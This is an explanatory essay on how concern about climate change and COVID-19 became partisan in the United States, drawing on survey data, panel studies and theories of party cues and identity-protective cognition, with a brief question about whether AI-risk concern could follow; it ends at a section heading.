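# How concern about climate change and COVID-19 became a mark of political identity, and whether concern about AI risk could follow

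## What it means for concern about a danger to become partisan

Concern about a danger is partisan when people's stated worry about it is a good predictor of how they vote. In the United States, this is true of climate change, and it became true of COVID-19 within months of the virus's arrival. Heat waves and viruses harm people of every party, so the dangers themselves do not obviously explain the pattern. One proposed explanation is that groups reward members who voice a fear the group has endorsed and dismiss fears their rivals have taken up. If that is right, the same thing could happen to concern about AI risk, meaning harms from AI systems that range from job loss to loss of human control.

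In the 2020 presidential campaign, supporters of the two candidates differed over how much climate change and the coronavirus mattered to their vote. Pew Research Center (2020) surveyed 11,001 adults, including 9,114 registered voters, between July 27 and August 2. Climate change was very important to the vote of 68% of supporters of Joe Biden, the Democrat, but only 11% of supporters of Donald Trump, the Republican, who placed it last of the twelve issues they rated. That gap of 57 percentage points was the widest on any issue in the survey. The coronavirus outbreak was very important to 82% of Biden supporters and 39% of Trump supporters, and by October the share of Trump supporters had fallen to 24% (Pew Research Center, *Only 24% of Trump supporters view the coronavirus outbreak*, 2020). These answers measure priorities as well as fear, since a voter can fear something and still rank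 the economy above it.

Matthew Burgess of the University of Colorado Boulder and his colleagues found in *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024) that climate opinion had a significant and growing effect on votes in 2016 and 2020, even after they controlled for demographics and opinions on other issues. Biden led by 75 points among voters who rated climate change "very important" and by 72 points among independents who did, according to figures from the report quoted in Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024). The team estimated that climate opinion shifted the national popular-vote margin by 3% or more in Biden's favour (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024). Their regressions don't distinguish voters who chose Biden because of climate change from voters who became concerned about climate change because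 Biden's party had endorsed that concern.

### Politicisation and polarisation

Politicisation happens when parties and their leaders take opposing public positions on a question, through speeches, votes and platforms. Polarisation happens when the opinions of two parties' supporters move apart. Researchers usually measure polarisation in surveys by the party gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. Polarisation can follow politicisation, but leaders sometimes disagree over a matter without their voters' opinions moving apart.

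The proposed link between the two is the party cue, a signal that a party or its leaders support or reject a position. A rival cue is one from the party a person opposes. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to COVID-19, argues that citizens follow cues because doing so saves them the work of forming an opinion on a hard question and reaffirms their attachment to the party. Cues should therefore matter most on new and technical questions, where people depend on the news for what they know. On this theory, the public avoids polarisation only if its leaders signal agreement.

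*Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* points out that American political elites had split over COVID-19 well before most of the public felt threatened by it. People with little at stake at that point may have relied on their leaders' cues and then interpreted later events through the attitudes they had formed.

When one party is much less concerned about a danger than the other, its members may be worried about something else. Raile, Haines and colleagues (2024), in *Political identity and risk politics*, surveyed people in April and September 2020, mostly in a single state. Democrats consistently saw the virus as the primary threat, while Republicans quickly turned to threats to their freedoms and to the economy. A poll about the virus alone would not have measured those Republican fears.

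### Private worry, survey answers and public speech

People may feel one way about a danger, tell a pollster something else and say a third thing in front of friends or colleagues. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein base a theory on the difference between people's private judgments of a risk and the judgments they express publicly. The public judgments depend partly on how voicing them would benefit or harm the speaker.

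Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view other than one's private view because of social pressure. His 1995 book, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines the private view as the one a person would express without that pressure. Kuran and Sunstein add a second term, knowledge falsification, for misstating how large one believes a risk to be, but preference falsification can cover both. Outright lying is the extreme case. More often, a person leaves out a doubt or presents mild concern as dread, or the reverse.

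The habit may be widespread. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. That figure includes even students who did so only once, though, and a campus is an unusual place.

Surveys are also prone to expressive responding, in which people give answers that show loyalty to their side rather than what they believe. They can do this without being pressured. A Republican who tells a stranger on the phone that climate change does not worry him may be siding against Democrats, much as a football fan might object to a fair penalty against his team.

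When enough people slightly misstate their views, others misjudge what they think. This creates a misperceived norm, a shared false belief about the views of most people or of most members of one's own group.

### The reward for voicing what one's group endorses

Kuran first worked out the reward half of the mechanism for a different purpose. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to know why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In his model each person weighs the reputation to be had from backing a side, which grows with the number of people already backing it, against the discomfort of betraying a private view. Let *x* be someone's private sympathy for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides with the opposition when

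F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

where F and f stand for the reputational rewards of backing the opposition and the government, and N for the satisfaction of being true to oneself. The merits of the two regimes appear nowhere in the formula, because one person's stance has next to no effect on which regime wins. Those with the strongest private objections to a side hold out against it longest. A small rise in *S* can also tip a few people, whose move then tips others.

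The same sum works for a danger if "this is serious" and "this is overblown" replace the opposition and the government. Kuran and Sunstein applied it this way a decade later. In their terms, approval subsidizes a statement and disapproval taxes it. A reputational cascade is a chain reaction in which people speak to earn approval and thereby add to the pressure on others. In their example, journalists and politicians denounce a company after a waste spill. The first people to notice join in to look virtuous, which alerts more people, and the campaign grows until it has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation. The process depends on people differing in how much they care and how soon they hear, because people who were all alike would all switch at once.

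Most of Kuran and Sunstein's article concerns national scares, such as the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, where nearly all the pressure was towards more fear. Party politics involves pressure in both directions, which the article's shorter discussion of local cascades helps explain. These cascades spread through one subgroup without affecting the rest of society. Kuran and Sunstein imagined one subgroup coming to agree that global warming is a fraud while another comes to agree that all pesticides are a grave hazard. They also imagined a society that treats people who stress the gravity of warming as fanatics, so that others who share the worry keep quiet. And they noted that condemnation from the wider public can feel like a reward to someone whose own circle applauds. Scorn from political rivals could likewise encourage people to repeat their views.

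The economist Eric Rasmusen noticed a basic gap in the theory early on. In *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, Rasmusen (1996) asked why other people should care about anyone's preferences. *Acceptable Discourse*, a later formal model, answers that an opinion is evidence of the speaker's values, and that people treat each other according to the values they think they see. On this account, a remark about sea levels can end a friendship because of what it suggests about the speaker's other views. Rasmusen also objected that people may copy an opinion because they trust the judgment of those who hold it, without thinking of their own reputation. Kuran and Sunstein accounted for this by pairing the reputational cascade with an informational one, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and they thought the two usually occur together.

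### The dismissal of what rivals endorse

The other half of the mechanism is how people weigh evidence. The main source here is the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who uses the term identity-protective cognition for judging evidence so as to stay in good standing with one's own group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes it as a fault in how people apply one step of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. The rule multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how much better new evidence fits the claim than the alternative. The rule doesn't specify how to arrive at that ratio. Someone seeking the truth bases it on the quality of the evidence, while someone protecting an identity bases it, without noticing, on how believing the evidence would affect their place in the group. Once a warning is associated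 with the other party, they give it a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes their belief.

Kahan thinks it can be rational for an individual to believe what his group believes. One citizen's beliefs about warming have no meaningful effect on the climate, but a belief that marks him as disloyal may badly damage his friendships. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) argues that the people best at avoiding misconceptions of science are the most polarised on such issues, and he blames "social meanings" that fuse a factual belief with a group's identity. That pattern is evidence against the idea that one side merely lacks information. It is weaker evidence that people are protecting their identity, since those who follow public affairs closely are also likely to know their party's position better.

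A widening gap between the parties does not prove that either side is reasoning badly, as one of Kahan's invented cases shows. Daphne, a Democrat, puts the odds that humans are causing climate change at 0.5 to 1. Rita, a Republican, puts them at 0.01 to 1. Both read the same study and give it a fair likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne moves to 1.5 to 1 and now thinks the claim is probably true, while Rita moves to 0.03 to 1 and still thinks it is almost certainly false. A yes-or-no survey would show the two parties moving apart after seeing the same evidence.

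Reward changes what people say about a danger but may leave their private worry unchanged, while dismissal changes the worry itself. If the party gap comes mostly from reward, it should shrink when people can answer in secret or have money at stake in answering correctly. If it comes mostly from dismissal, it should persist in both cases. Kuran and Sunstein expected reward to produce sincere belief over time, because people who hear no one express doubts eventually stop having them.

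### A worked illustration

Social reward alone could make two groups differ widely in how many members speak about a danger, even if neither group dismisses it. In an invented example, private worry in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a person speaks when their worry plus the group's approval exceeds 6. If approval is zero in both groups, everyone whose worry is above 6 speaks, which is 40% of each group. If approval is instead +2 in one group and −2 in the other, the threshold falls to 4 in the first group, where 60% speak, and rises to 8 in the second, where 20% speak. The groups now differ by 40 points in public speech, although their levels of private worry are the same.

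Some of that approval can come from other group members rather than from leaders. Suppose a leader's endorsement is worth +1, which raises the share of members who speak from 40% to 50%, and each 10-point rise in that share adds another 0.5 of approval. The share then rises to 55%, then 57.5%, and eventually settles at 60%. In the other group, a rejection worth −1 lowers the share to 20% by the same process. This is a small reputational cascade, and it doubles the leaders' initial effect. It also creates a misperceived norm, because members of the disapproving group hear only 20% of their peers speak, when 40% would speak without the disapproval.

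The same figures could come from honest disagreement. If there were no social pressure, but everyone's worry were 2 points higher in one group and 2 points lower in the other, 60% and 20% would again speak. Public statements alone are therefore not enough to tell social pressure from honest disagreement.

### Rival explanations

At least six other accounts could produce a party gap in concern:

- Values may differ, since liberals see more risk than conservatives do in hazards to the collective such as climate change, according to research that *Exploring Conceptualizations of COVID-19 Risk in Ideologically Distinct Online Communities* cites.
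- People may doubt a danger because they dislike the likely remedy, an idea that Kahan and his colleagues tested by telling people about a different one.
- Democrats and Republicans may trust different sources and reason soundly from what those sources tell them, although experiments suggest that group loyalty affects whom people accept as an expert.
- The danger may have come closer to one party's supporters than to the other's, which is why *Understanding American Public Support for COVID-19 Risk Mitigation* examined experience of the pandemic separately from political attitudes.
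- Industries that would pay for the remedy may have campaigned to make the danger look small, and found a readier audience in one party.
- Sorting may be at work, meaning that the party gap widens because people change party to match their views, not views to match their party.

Some of these overlap with the social mechanism. An industry campaign may succeed by persuading a party's leaders, who then influence their voters, and people may trust a source because of its politics. Sorting is a more distinct alternative, and voting in 2020 is consistent with it. Anthropocene Magazine reports that a quarter of the Republicans who called climate change "very important" voted for Biden, and some of them may since have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Exposure seems less likely to fully explain the gap on COVID-19. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19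 Pandemic* describes an analysis of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted perceived threat and support for restrictions more strongly than losing a job or wages did, though losing wages differs from catching the virus or having a relative die of it.

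## Opinion surveys: how the party gaps on climate change and COVID-19 opened

In 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans when they thought the effects of global warming would begin. Almost equal shares of Republicans (47%) and Democrats (46%) said the effects had already begun, as the sociologist Riley Dunlap reported in *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 analysis for Gallup. By March 2026 the shares were 28% and 82%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

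The question offers five answers: the effects have already begun, they will start within a few years, they will start within the respondent's lifetime, they will affect only future generations, or they will never happen. Someone who doesn't choose the first answer may still believe that the planet will warm, though 36% of Republicans chose "never" in 2026.

*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) tracks the answers year by year from 1997 to 2016. Its figures count independents who lean towards a party as members of that party, but Gallup's own 2026 figures keep independents separate.

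| Year | Republicans who say the effects have begun | Democrats who say so | Party gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

Counting independents who lean toward a party with that party barely changes the gap in 2008, which is 35 points without the leaners and 34 with them. It makes more difference in 1997, when the Democratic share is 46% without them and 52% with them. Gallup's 2026 poll of 1,000 adults had a margin of error of 4 points (Miami Herald, 2026), and the margin for each party is wider because each is only part of the sample. A five-point change from one year to the next may therefore be sampling error, but the change since 1997 is far too large to be explained that way.

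Democrats moved further than Republicans. Excluding leaners, the Democratic share rose by 36 points between 1997 and 2026, while the Republican share fell by 19. Learning from stronger evidence could explain the Democratic rise, but it less easily explains the Republican fall. Rita, the sceptical Republican in Kahan's invented case, moved slightly towards the claim after reading a sound study, whereas actual Republicans moved away from it as the scientific evidence got stronger.

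Dunlap found that between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who said most scientists believed global warming was occurring rose from 39% to 56%. Over the same years, the share who thought its effects had begun fell from 47% to 41%, and the share who thought the news exaggerated its seriousness rose from 34% to 59%. This is roughly what identity-protective cognition would predict, since people heard a warning and gave it little weight. But people who had come to distrust scientists or journalists for some other reason would give the same answers.

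### Worry about climate change

Gallup separately reads out a list of environmental problems and asks how much people "personally worry" about each: a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worry a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre. In 2026, 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. Democrats have averaged 69% since 2017, up from 49% between 2009 and 2016.

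Worry about climate change has sometimes fallen in both parties at once. Between 2007 and 2011, the share worrying a great deal fell from 58% to 36% among Democrats and from 24% to 13% among Republicans, according to Dunlap and colleagues, who think economic worries probably explain the low point in 2011. The party gap narrowed from 34 to 23 points, but only because the Democratic share started higher and had further to fall, so a narrower gap does not always mean that the parties are coming to agree.

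Republican belief in warming fell especially fast after 2008. According to Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, the share of Republicans who thought climate change was happening peaked during John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and then dropped 14% by 2010 (Axios, 2018). Leiserowitz called McCain, the Republican candidate, a "climate champion", which would fit the idea that voters follow their leaders. Gallup's figures fit that idea less well, because the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun was higher in 2007 (46%) than in 2008 (42%). Democratic belief also fell by 6 points between 2008 and 2010, during a recession that affected everyone.

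Dunlap and colleagues measured how well party predicts one person's worry, which percentages for whole parties don't show. They calculated the correlation between worry and party, scoring Republicans 1, independents 2 and Democrats 3. It was 0.30 in 2001, 0.44 in 2008 and 0.49 in 2016. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other can statistically account for, so party could account for about 9% of the variation in worry in 2001 and about 24% in 2016. That is a lot for one three-point scale, but about three-quarters of the variation in 2016 was still due to differences within the parties and to error.

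Some of those differences are ideological. In 2016, 67% of liberal Democrats worried a great deal, compared with 14% of conservative Republicans. That 53-point gap was wider than the 35-point gap between all Democrats and all Republicans.

### Pew and Yale figures from 2025 and 2026

Other pollsters find similar gaps, although their estimates of overall opinion differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults. Counting independents who lean toward each party, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. The gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since Pew began this series in 2016. Pew's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans in the March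 2026 survey said climate change was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit.

In three polls from the spring of 2026, the share of Americans who blamed human activity for climate change was 64% (Gallup), 48% (Pew) and 59% (Yale and George Mason universities, reported in the National Center for Science Education's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2026). Question wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes. Pew also lets them say that there is no solid evidence of warming (12% did) or that they are not sure (17%). The Yale question asks people to assume that warming is happening. Following one question over time is safer than comparing answers to different questions.

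The Yale and George Mason team also asks registered voters whether global warming is "very important" to their vote. In autumn 2025, 65% of liberal Democrats and 4% of conservative Republicans said it was, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. Since 2014, the share had risen 12 points among liberal Democrats and fallen 4 points among conservative Republicans. Over the same period, it rose 9 points among more moderate Democrats and fell 3 points among more moderate Republicans.

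The social explanation doesn't easily explain the views of young Republicans. About four in ten Republicans under 30 told Pew Research Center that human activity was the main cause of warming, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group came of age when scepticism was already common in their party, so if the desire for the party's approval strongly influenced members' views, one might expect it to have shaped theirs most. They may have friends in both parties, they may become more doubtful with age, or some may leave the party. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

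### Education and scientific literacy

The party gap on climate change is larger among people with more education. If it existed because Republicans knew less about the climate, it should be smaller in that group. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats and liberals, people with more education were more concerned and held beliefs closer to the scientific consensus. This relationship was weaker among Republicans and conservatives, and sometimes reversed.

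Dunlap and colleagues later found that the party gap was wider among college graduates. Between 2001 and 2008, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans without a college degree thought the effects of warming had begun, a gap of 15 points. Among graduates the shares were 79% and 49%, a gap of 30 points. From 2009 to 2016 the gap was 29 points among non-graduates and 45 among graduates. By then Republicans' views barely differed by education, with 35% of non-graduates and 36% of graduates saying the effects had begun.

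Republicans' doubt was more strongly related to how well they thought they understood the issue. From 2010 to 2016, 40% of Republicans who said they did not understand global warming very well thought its effects had begun, compared with 25% of those who said they did understand it. Among Democrats, the shares were 68% and 76%. People were rating their own understanding, though, and those who feel confident can be wrong.

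A test of actual knowledge gave a similar result. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Braman, Kahan and others, 2012) compared people by their science literacy and technical reasoning. The highest scorers were the most divided by cultural outlook over climate change, but not the most worried about it. The study grouped people by cultural values, including how egalitarian they were, rather than by party as the polls do. Kahan told Science News for *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy* that strong egalitarians tended to be morally ambivalent about markets because they blamed markets for social disparities.

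Braman and his co-authors explain the result by what people stand to lose personally when they disagree with their own group, as Kahan did in his later work. On this account, people who are good at handling evidence are also good at finding reasons to keep the belief that suits their group. The political scientist Arthur Lupia similarly told Science News that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to produce counterarguments.

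The same pattern could also arise because better-educated people know their party's position better, and Pew's 2026 survey is consistent with either explanation. In that survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree said human activity was the main cause of warming, compared with 63% of those with a high school diploma or less. Only about a fifth of Republicans said so at every level of education, but those with more education were more likely to attribute warming to natural patterns. Among Republicans, 48% of those with a postgraduate degree did so, compared with 29% of those with a high school diploma or less.

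### How sorting can open a gap

All these climate figures compare people who call themselves Republicans or Democrats at the time of the survey. Who belongs to each party changes between surveys, and that can create a party gap even if no one changes their mind about climate change.

A party gap can open because people switch parties, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 50 people in each party worry about a danger. If 20 worried Republicans become Democrats and 20 unworried Democrats become Republicans, then 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans worry, and the gap has grown from zero to 40 points.

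Dunlap and McCright knew of the problem. They attribute the growing divide to "party sorting", according to The Society Pages, a sociology website, but use the phrase for two processes. People may choose a party partly because of its position on climate change, as in the example, or they may adopt the position of a party they already belong to. Both processes produce the same pair of lines on a graph, but only the second involves people changing their minds under a party's influence.

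In the example, each pair of people who swap parties adds two points to the gap. For sorting to produce a gap of 54 points, as in Gallup's 2026 poll, through swaps alone, more than a quarter of each party (27 members) would have to switch. Over 29 years, however, many older voters die and younger ones take their place. A worried 18-year-old who joins the Democrats and an unworried one who joins the Republicans widen the gap without either having changed party or opinion.

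Sorting also can't change the national total. In the example, 100 of the 200 people worry both before and after the swap. In the Gallup series, the share of all adults who said the effects of warming had begun rose from 48% in 1997 to 61% in 2026. Something besides sorting must explain that rise, such as people changing their minds or new generations starting out with different views.

To see whether party members changed their minds, researchers need a panel, a survey that interviews the same people more than once. It helps to record each person's party before the danger becomes a political issue. For climate change, that would have meant starting in the 1990s or earlier. COVID-19 was much easier to study this way because the virus was new and the gap opened within months.

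### The first months of COVID-19

At the start of the pandemic, most Republicans and most Democrats agreed with restrictions on public gatherings and nonessential businesses, according to Tyson, Lipka and Deane (2025), in *5 Years Later*, a Pew report. In the first weeks, most Americans also thought public health officials were doing a good or excellent job, Tyson said in an interview described in WBHM's *In their own words*. Republicans grew more critical of restrictions over the following months. The share of Republicans who rated public health officials positively fell by 58 percentage points between spring 2020 and the start of 2022.

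In *Politicization of a Pathogen*, Relihan, Holman and colleagues (2023) followed the same people through the first part of this period. They used a panel that the research organisation NORC had recruited at random from American households. NORC had asked members about their party at least three months before the pandemic, so nobody could have chosen a party for its position on the virus. The first survey ran from March 18 to April 18, 2020, and 6,514 people completed it, 58% of those invited. The second ran from September 26 to October 16, and 5,661 people completed it.

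In both surveys, participants said how often they had felt various fears about the pandemic in the past week. They estimated their percentage chance of catching the coronavirus in the next three months, and of dying if they caught it. They also reported how often they took precautions, such as avoiding public places. For comparison, they estimated their chance of catching seasonal flu, which the parties were not arguing about.

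The researchers placed people on a five-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The figures below give the change in each response, in standard deviations, associated with a move of one standard deviation towards the Republican end. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, so questions with different scales can be compared. The figures are adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, employment, region, past mental health diagnoses and hours spent following COVID-19 news.

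| Response | March–April 2020 | September–October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of COVID-19 and its consequences | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Estimated chance of catching it | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Estimated chance of dying if infected | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Estimated chance of catching flu | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Precautions | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Republicans reported slightly less fear of COVID-19 than Democrats in spring, and by autumn the gap had nearly doubled. The gap doubled for the estimated risk of death and more than tripled for precautions, but it did not grow for the estimated chance of infection. Party had almost no relationship with answers about flu either time, which suggests that Republicans were not just calmer about illness in general.

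These effects are still modest. Fear of COVID-19 was much more weakly related to party in this panel than worry about climate change was in Gallup's polls, where the correlation reached 0.49, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The way the researchers measured fear may be part of the reason. They averaged ten items, which included civil unrest and the pandemic's economic consequences as well as infection and death. If Republicans worried more about the economy and Democrats worried more about the virus, the average would hide some of the difference.

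The growth in the gap on precautions also needs some caution, because some of it could come from items added to the list. The spring list included buying extra household supplies and cancelling travel plans. The autumn list dropped those and added choosing outdoor activities over indoor ones and avoiding nonessential personal care services.

Republicans also differed among themselves. In spring, Trump voters and other Republicans reported similar levels of fear, but by autumn Trump voters' fear was 0.26 standard deviations lower. The difference in precautions grew from 0.08 to 0.68 standard deviations. The two groups gave similar estimates of their risk of flu. Relihan and colleagues take these results as support for the view that leaders influenced people's responses, since Trump had played down the virus.

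Some of that split, however, could reflect people moving between groups. The researchers defined Trump supporters by their 2016 vote in the first survey and by their 2020 vote or voting intention in the second. A Republican who voted for Trump in 2016 but came to fear the virus and turned against him over the summer would have moved from one group to the other. The number of people they classed as Republican also rose from 1,822 to 2,050, even though the panel had shrunk, so membership of that category may have changed too.

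Their result on vaccines avoids this problem because it uses only political information from before the pandemic. In autumn 2020, people who had identified more strongly as Republican said they were less likely to take a COVID-19 vaccine once one was available (−0.19). When the researchers also controlled for religion, trust in scientists and a tendency to believe in conspiracies, the relationship shrank to −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't rule out an effect of party, because they measured trust and conspiracy beliefs in autumn 2020, and party may already have changed how much people trusted scientists and, through that, their view of the vaccine.

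The panel is reasonable evidence that many people's responses to COVID-19 diverged after they had chosen a party. It does not show why, and Relihan and colleagues say they could not test the mechanism. Party leaders, news sources, friends and the spread of the virus were all changing over the same six months.

In their two surveys from 2020, Raile and colleagues found that people's views of the pandemic's risks corresponded with the partisan news sources they used. The results also supported the idea that people judged leaders' messages through their party loyalties. By September, views of the risks had grown stronger and more consistent within each party. The team argues that leaders in a country already this divided can quickly extend the conflict to a new danger. People choose their news sources, though, so the correspondence doesn't show whether the news changed their views or they picked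 news that suited them.

### Who misjudged the risk

A party gap also doesn't show which party is closer to the truth. In December 2020, Gallup and the investment firm Franklin Templeton asked 5,000 adults what percentage of people infected with the coronavirus had needed hospital care. The correct answer at the time was between 1% and 5%. Only 18% of respondents got it right, and Republicans did so more often (26%) than Democrats (10%).

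Many people greatly overestimated the risk of hospitalisation from COVID-19. In the same series of surveys, 41% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said that at least half of those infected needed hospital treatment, as the North Carolina television station WRAL reported. That is at least ten times the true rate. Because so many Republicans also overestimated this risk, WRAL's summary of the study, that Republicans underestimate the risks and Democrats overestimate them, is too simple on hospitalisation.

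Errors by both parties are consistent with people taking their view of a danger from their own side, but questions about rare outcomes are hard even for people with no political motive. In the study's first round, in July 2020, people in every age group were about equally likely to worry about serious health consequences if they caught the virus, according to Franklin Templeton, although older people were in far more danger. That round used an opt-in web sample, which is less reliable than a random one.

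### Views of the pandemic five years on

In February 2025, Tyson and colleagues reported on their October 2024 survey of 9,593 American adults. Only 21% called COVID-19 a major threat to the health of the population, and 56% thought it was no longer something people needed to worry about much.

The parties still disagreed about how serious COVID-19 was. About six in ten Republicans said it was now no worse than a cold or flu, while 76% of Democrats said it was worse. 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans said they worried that the country wasn't taking the virus seriously enough. Personal experience doesn't explain much of the gap, because nearly the same share of each party said they had tested positive or were fairly sure they had been infected.

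They disagreed even more about the past. Eight in ten Republicans said the news media had exaggerated the risks, compared with three in ten Democrats. Asked about restrictions in their own area, 62% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats said there should have been fewer.

Some of the disagreement has spread to trust in scientists and to childhood vaccines. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in October 2023. By March 2023, support for requiring schoolchildren to have the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had fallen by 12 points, almost entirely among Republicans. Large shares of adults still thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, though.

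## Speeches, votes and news coverage: who took sides first

If party cues explain why voters disagree about climate change and COVID-19, party leaders should have disagreed before voters did. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that political leaders' behaviour is often the reason public attitudes harden and diverge. Researchers can check the order by comparing the dates of speeches, votes and news stories with polls.

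### Climate change from 1988 to 2010

The Republican George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In office he resisted binding limits on emissions, but in 1992 he signed the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change, and the Senate approved it the same year. Voters in both parties were about equally worried. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) reports that in 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming.

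The parties began to separate over the Kyoto Protocol, a December 1997 treaty that set binding limits on emissions. In July 1997 the Senate was still united, voting 95–0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's Democratic administration signed the protocol anyway, and Vice President Al Gore was its best-known champion. George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected it in 2001. The parties were arguing about a remedy, so a politician could oppose Kyoto while accepting that the planet was warming.

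Some leading Republicans still wanted action on climate change after Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. John McCain proposed a cap on emissions in his 2008 presidential campaign. The same year Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement that called for action. Gore's organisation paid for it. By 2011 Gingrich was running for president, and he called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years.

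Republican leaders turned against climate action in 2009 and 2010, after Barack Obama took office. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill capping emissions, with eight Republicans in favour, but the bill failed in the Senate the following year. The Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, campaigned against it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had called for action on climate change, lost his seat to a primary challenger in 2010. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores House members on their climate votes. The parties' average scores were already far apart in 2007 and further apart by 2021.

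Leaders therefore split first over what to do. When Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, the party gap on whether the effects of warming had begun was only 12 points, and it had grown to 34 by 2008. Republican belief fell most steeply between 2008 and 2010, when Republican leaders also changed their position, and annual polls are too infrequent to show who moved first. Inglis's defeat suggests that some Republican voters moved before their representatives did.

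### Politicians in climate news

Few people read congressional speeches, so a leader's position usually reaches voters through the news. Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, used computers to analyse all the climate articles in major American newspapers over those years. Politicians appeared more often over time and scientists less often, a trend the researchers call politicization. The language used about Democrats also grew more distinct from the language used about Republicans, which they call polarization. Both terms describe the content of newspapers, so these findings don't show how readers reacted.

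In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017), sociologists Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle tried to measure how the public reacted to leaders' cues on climate change. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 into a quarterly index of concern. Pollsters word their questions differently, so Carmichael and Brulle compared answers to each question only with answers to the same question at other times, then merged the trends. To measure leaders' cues, they scored climate editorials and press releases from a congressional database, giving each statement 1 if it supported climate science or climate action and 0 if it opposed them.

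In Carmichael and Brulle's model, leaders' cues, advocacy campaigns, the weather and the economy all influenced concern. News coverage did too, but the amount of coverage depended largely on leaders' cues and the economy. Publicising scientific information had no effect. The model uses only 52 quarters of data, and Carmichael and Brulle warn that it is probably overfitted, meaning that it may partly describe accidents of that period. It also tracks concern across the whole country, which can change while the party gap stays the same.

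*The great divide* analyzes concern among Democrats and Republicans separately, from 2001 to 2014. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster found that the release of scientific findings raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans. Some of their results suggest that Republicans became less concerned when liberal media presented them with opposing arguments. Extreme weather had no effect on either party, although the other model found that weather influenced national concern. The two papers share two authors and cover nearly the same years, so their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one model of this kind.

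Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives who follow the news doubt climate change because they reject science more readily in general. The study compared climate change with evolution, which conservatives also tend to doubt but which politicians argue about far less. News exposure was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science should have produced the same pattern for both. Tesler also compared different periods, countries and experimental conditions, and found that opinion on warming moved strongly with the prevalence of ideological cues.

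This supports the idea that well-informed sceptics doubt climate change because they have heard more political messages about it. It doesn't show which party's messages had that effect, because a conservative who watches the news every evening hears both Republicans playing down warming and Democrats warning about it.

### Republican doubt and Democratic warnings

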